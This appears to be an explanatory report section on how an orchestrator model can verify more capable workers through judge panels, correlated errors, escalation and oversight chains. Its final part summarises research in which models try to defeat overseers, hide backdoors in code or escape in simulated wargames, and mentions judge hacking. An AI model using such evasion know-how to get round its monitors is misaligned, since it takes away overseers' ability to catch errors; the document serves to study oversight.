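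The developer would have to repeat much of this audit after changing the worker, or after using the student to reward a worker in training, since training against a judge encourages judge hacking. With 3,000 expert labels, the developer could also train the student directly on some of them. Li and Cai prove, for a simplified setting, that weak labels still help when true labels are few relative to the complexity of what the student must learn, and the weak supervisors together capture most of what it must learn. With enough true labels, the orchestrator's own labels add little.

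## How can an orchestrator combine checks to exceed its own ability?

An orchestrator that misses many errors alone can ask several judges and combine their verdicts. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong results, and their mistakes are independent. A majority accepts a wrong result when exactly two judges accept it (3 × 0.3² × 0.7) or all three do (0.3³), a total of 21.6%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority still accepts 30%.

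Requiring all three judges to approve is much stricter than requiring a majority. The panel would accept only 2.7% of wrong results if the judges were independent, but it accepts more when they share mistakes. Suppose the judges always give the same verdict on half of the wrong results and judge the other half independently. The panel then accepts about 16% of wrong results, six times as many as fully independent judges would. Requiring unanimity also rejects more correct work. If each judge independently accepts 90% of correct results, all three approve only 73% of them, while a majority approves 97%.

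More judges can't make up for this. By a formula in *SLMJury*, if *K* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. When ρ is 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones and thirty are worth 1.9.

### Weighting judges without an answer key

A majority vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. A developer could give better judges more weight, but measuring their accuracy normally requires known answers. Sometimes the developer can instead estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement among the judges.

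Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of results, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, that each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong results, and that all three do better than guessing. Let *x* be 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge. The product of any two judges' *x* values equals 2 × their agreement rate − 1, so the three products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. For judge A, *x*² is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *x* is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

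*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies a more general version of this idea in a system called Weaver. Weaver combines 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and each method had to pick one answer per question.

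| How the answer was picked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

*Weaver*, a blog post by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that single judges were right 43% to 62% of the time on graduate-level science questions. When 20 or more judges agreed, their verdict was right 91% of the time, but when they split evenly it was right only 48% of the time. An orchestrator could therefore use disagreement as a sign that a result needs a better check.

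Weaver still needs known answers for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the worker is right. Its judges had up to 72 billion parameters, so some were as large as the model they were checking. The result shows that many unreliable judges can make a good panel, but it is weaker evidence that this works when the judges are far less capable than the worker.

The assumption of independent errors is more worrying. In the earlier example, suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are two versions of one model that always agree and are right 70% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 66% of results. The same calculation now gives B and C an estimated accuracy of 100% and A only 66%, so the weighted vote would follow B and C.

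This problem arises with real judges. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an established method that assumes independence did worse than a simple average in 7 of 10 settings on Weaver's data. The paper's own method, also called FUSE, first chooses the score at which each judge's verdict becomes a "yes", so that the verdicts look as independent as possible. It can measure how far they depart from independence without any known answers. FUSE typically matched or beat methods that use some labels, including Weaver, but it did not clearly beat a simple average on olympiad problems.

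### Judges that make the same mistakes

The best jury in *SLMJury* barely beat the best single judge, but this is weak evidence about how well juries would work for an orchestrator. The judges saw the correct answers, so they mostly had to compare a worker's answer with the key. The juries also lacked variety. They were drawn from five judges, three versions of Phi-4 and two of Qwen3, so every jury of three contained at least two models from the same family.

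Shared mistakes are common even between models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds more overlap between models that share a developer or base architecture.

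Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. These models are now old, and the results are correlations. If the trend has continued, replacing every judge on a jury with a stronger model could improve the individual judgements but reduce the benefit of combining them.

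One remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family than the worker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of task, measuring how much more often the answers a checker accepted were right than answers in general. Models helped least when checking their own answers, somewhat more with answers from other models in their family, and most with answers from other families. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but no better at checking their own.

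Some of that advantage may come from the choice of workers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, mostly checked weaker workers when checking outside their own family, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker workers' errors are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also counted a base model and its further-trained version as separate families. Still, Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the worker's, which supports choosing a checker that is a different kind of model from the worker.

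A less accurate second judge can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the first judge accepts 30% of wrong results, and the orchestrator accepts a result only if both judges do. If the second judge accepts 20% of wrong results, and the first accepts all of those too, the orchestrator accepts 20% of wrong results. If the second judge accepts 40% but its errors are independent of the first's, the orchestrator accepts only 12%.

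*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for the same idea, applied to checking a worker's output. If a checker nominally catches a share *q* of errors, and its errors have correlation ρ with the worker's, its useful detection rate is *q*(1 − ρ). The paper suggests that a checker starting afresh when the worker hands over its result will share fewer errors than a worker checking itself midway. That fits other evidence on self-correction, but it has not yet been tested directly by running the same checking instructions in both positions.

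### Choosing among several attempts

An orchestrator can also combine many weak comparisons between a worker's attempts. Boosting, a classical machine-learning method, builds an accurate classifier from ones only slightly better than guessing. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) does something similar while the system is running, without training any model.

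GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight separate repairs for each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Critics screened the repairs, and comparators then judged the remaining repairs in pairs. The system chose the repair that won the most comparisons. A single attempt was correct on 67.0% of issues, at least one of the eight was correct on 79.0%, and the chosen repair was correct on 76.4%.

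The system therefore recovered 78% of the gain possible with perfect selection. Of the 118 issues it still got wrong, about 105 had no correct repair among the eight, so better judging could have fixed only about 13. Doubling the attempts to 16 would not have helped much either, because it raised the share of issues with a correct repair only to 79.2%.

With another worker, Qwen3.6-27B, the main limit was selection. The worker produced at least one correct repair on 79.2% of issues, but the comparators chose a correct one on only 67.0%, not far above the roughly 63% for a single attempt. When the comparators could read the rest of the code base, they chose correctly from the same repairs on 69.6% of issues. Their accuracy on individual pairs rose only from 54% to 59%, counting a tie as half right.

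In theory, repeated votes can turn a slight advantage into a reliable choice. If a comparator picks the better of two repairs 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes is right about 98% of the time. But more votes don't correct a consistent bias. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, going from one vote per pair to three raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.2%.

### When to call a stronger check

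Sometimes an orchestrator can use a much better check, such as a stronger model or a human expert, but only on some results. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study how to decide when to use the stronger check. A weaker checker that uses fewer resources gives each result a score between 0 and 1. The orchestrator accepts results above a high threshold, rejects those below a low one, and sends the rest to the stronger check.

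The thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose the strong check costs £1, accepting a wrong result costs £10, and rejecting a correct one costs £2. Suppose also that the cheap checker's scores are calibrated, so results with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Accepting such a result has an expected cost of £3, rejecting it costs £1.40 on average, and using the strong check costs £1, so the orchestrator should use the strong check. With these costs, it should accept results scoring above 0.9, reject those below 0.5, and send the rest to the strong check.

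A perfectly calibrated checker may still be unable to tell good work from bad. For example, if 80% of the worker's results are right, a checker can be perfectly calibrated by giving every result a score of 0.8. The orchestrator saves money only when the evidence justifies many scores close to 0 or 1.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the thresholds whenever the strong check shows that the weak one was wrong, rather than assuming calibration. It also sends a random sample of confidently accepted and rejected results to the strong check, because otherwise the orchestrator might never discover that its confident verdicts had become unreliable.

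On small Sudoku puzzles, using the strong check on every move solved 44.2% of puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The weak check alone solved 33.6%. With both error targets set at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. It reduced strong checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, reaching 60% accuracy with about 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8.

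The algorithm guarantees limits on the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but only averaged over all the work. Suppose 1,000 results are wrong, of which 900 are programs and 100 are legal memos. An orchestrator that accepts 9 of these programs and 41 of these memos has a false acceptance rate of 5%, even though it accepts 41% of the wrong memos. A developer who wants a limit for each kind of work has to apply the algorithm to each kind separately.

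The guarantee is also loose for small samples. With 1,000 wrong results and random checks on 10% of confident verdicts, a single term in the formula adds about 30 percentage points to the target rate at 95% confidence. In the experiments, actual error rates settled near their targets, so the algorithm seems to work much better than it guarantees. All of this assumes the strong check is correct, which is reasonable for a Sudoku solution but less so for a stronger model's opinion of a memo.

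### Chains of overseers

If the gap between orchestrator and worker is too wide, a developer could put other models between them. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such chains would work against models that try to defeat oversight.

They use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

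1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins one game in 11. Each model has a general rating, from a website where people vote on chatbots' replies, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and then levels off.

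The table gives their estimates for overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps in the chain.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the player secretly working against it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a deliberately hidden fault | 10.0% |
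| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge could get half the debates right by guessing, so even the debate figure, which is much higher than the others, is discouraging. All four estimates fall further as the capability gap grows.

Adding steps to a chain of oversight doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose overseer and opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time. But if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, adding a middle model raises success from 50% to 58%. Chains therefore suit tasks where catching a problem is easier than hiding it.

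These numbers are rough estimates for real systems. Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the chains, assuming that the steps are independent and that each model becomes trustworthy once its overseer succeeds. They also extended the fitted lines without any levelling off. The opponents were told to deceive, so the results don't give the error rate for honest workers. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because they more often wrote a working backdoor, and those backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker models' working ones.

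### One software task, from tests to refusal

Suppose a company wants its billing program to refund unused days when a customer cancels mid-month, and a subagent more capable than the orchestrator returns a patch. To see how the checks combine, imagine 1,000 patches for jobs like this, 800 of them correct. The detection rates in this example are invented.

The orchestrator starts with tests based on the company's requirements. These catch a patch that crashes or refunds the wrong amount on a date the tests cover, but miss a leap-year mistake if no test uses a leap year. Suppose they catch half of the wrong patches and pass all the correct ones. Then 100 wrong patches remain.

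A critic from a different model family then reads the code and the requirements, but not the worker's explanation. It can catch the leap-year mistake, and if it names a date on which the program fails, the orchestrator can run the program to confirm. It will probably miss a misunderstanding it shares with the worker, such as assuming that refunds include a set-up fee. Suppose it objects to 60 of the 100 wrong patches and 80 of the 800 correct ones, and the orchestrator can't settle any of these objections itself.

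The orchestrator escalates those 140 patches to an engineer who knows the billing rules. The engineer can catch mistakes that depend on this knowledge and dismiss false objections. If the engineer is right 95% of the time, the system accepts 796 correct patches and 43 wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted patches are correct, compared with 80% of the worker's original patches.

Of the 43 errors, 40 never reached the engineer because they passed the tests and the critic did not object. A better engineer would catch almost none of them. Randomly auditing 10% of the 760 undisputed patches would find about four and show the developer how common such errors are. If the critic shared more of the worker's blind spots and objected to only 20 of the wrong patches, 81 errors would get through and about 91% of the accepted patches would be correct.

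The engineer won't be able to settle some disputes either. For example, the contract may not say whether the day of cancellation counts as used. The orchestrator should then refuse to accept the patch and ask the company which rule it wants. Refusal can stop an error that no checker can identify, including a gap in the original request, but only if an earlier check has raised a doubt.
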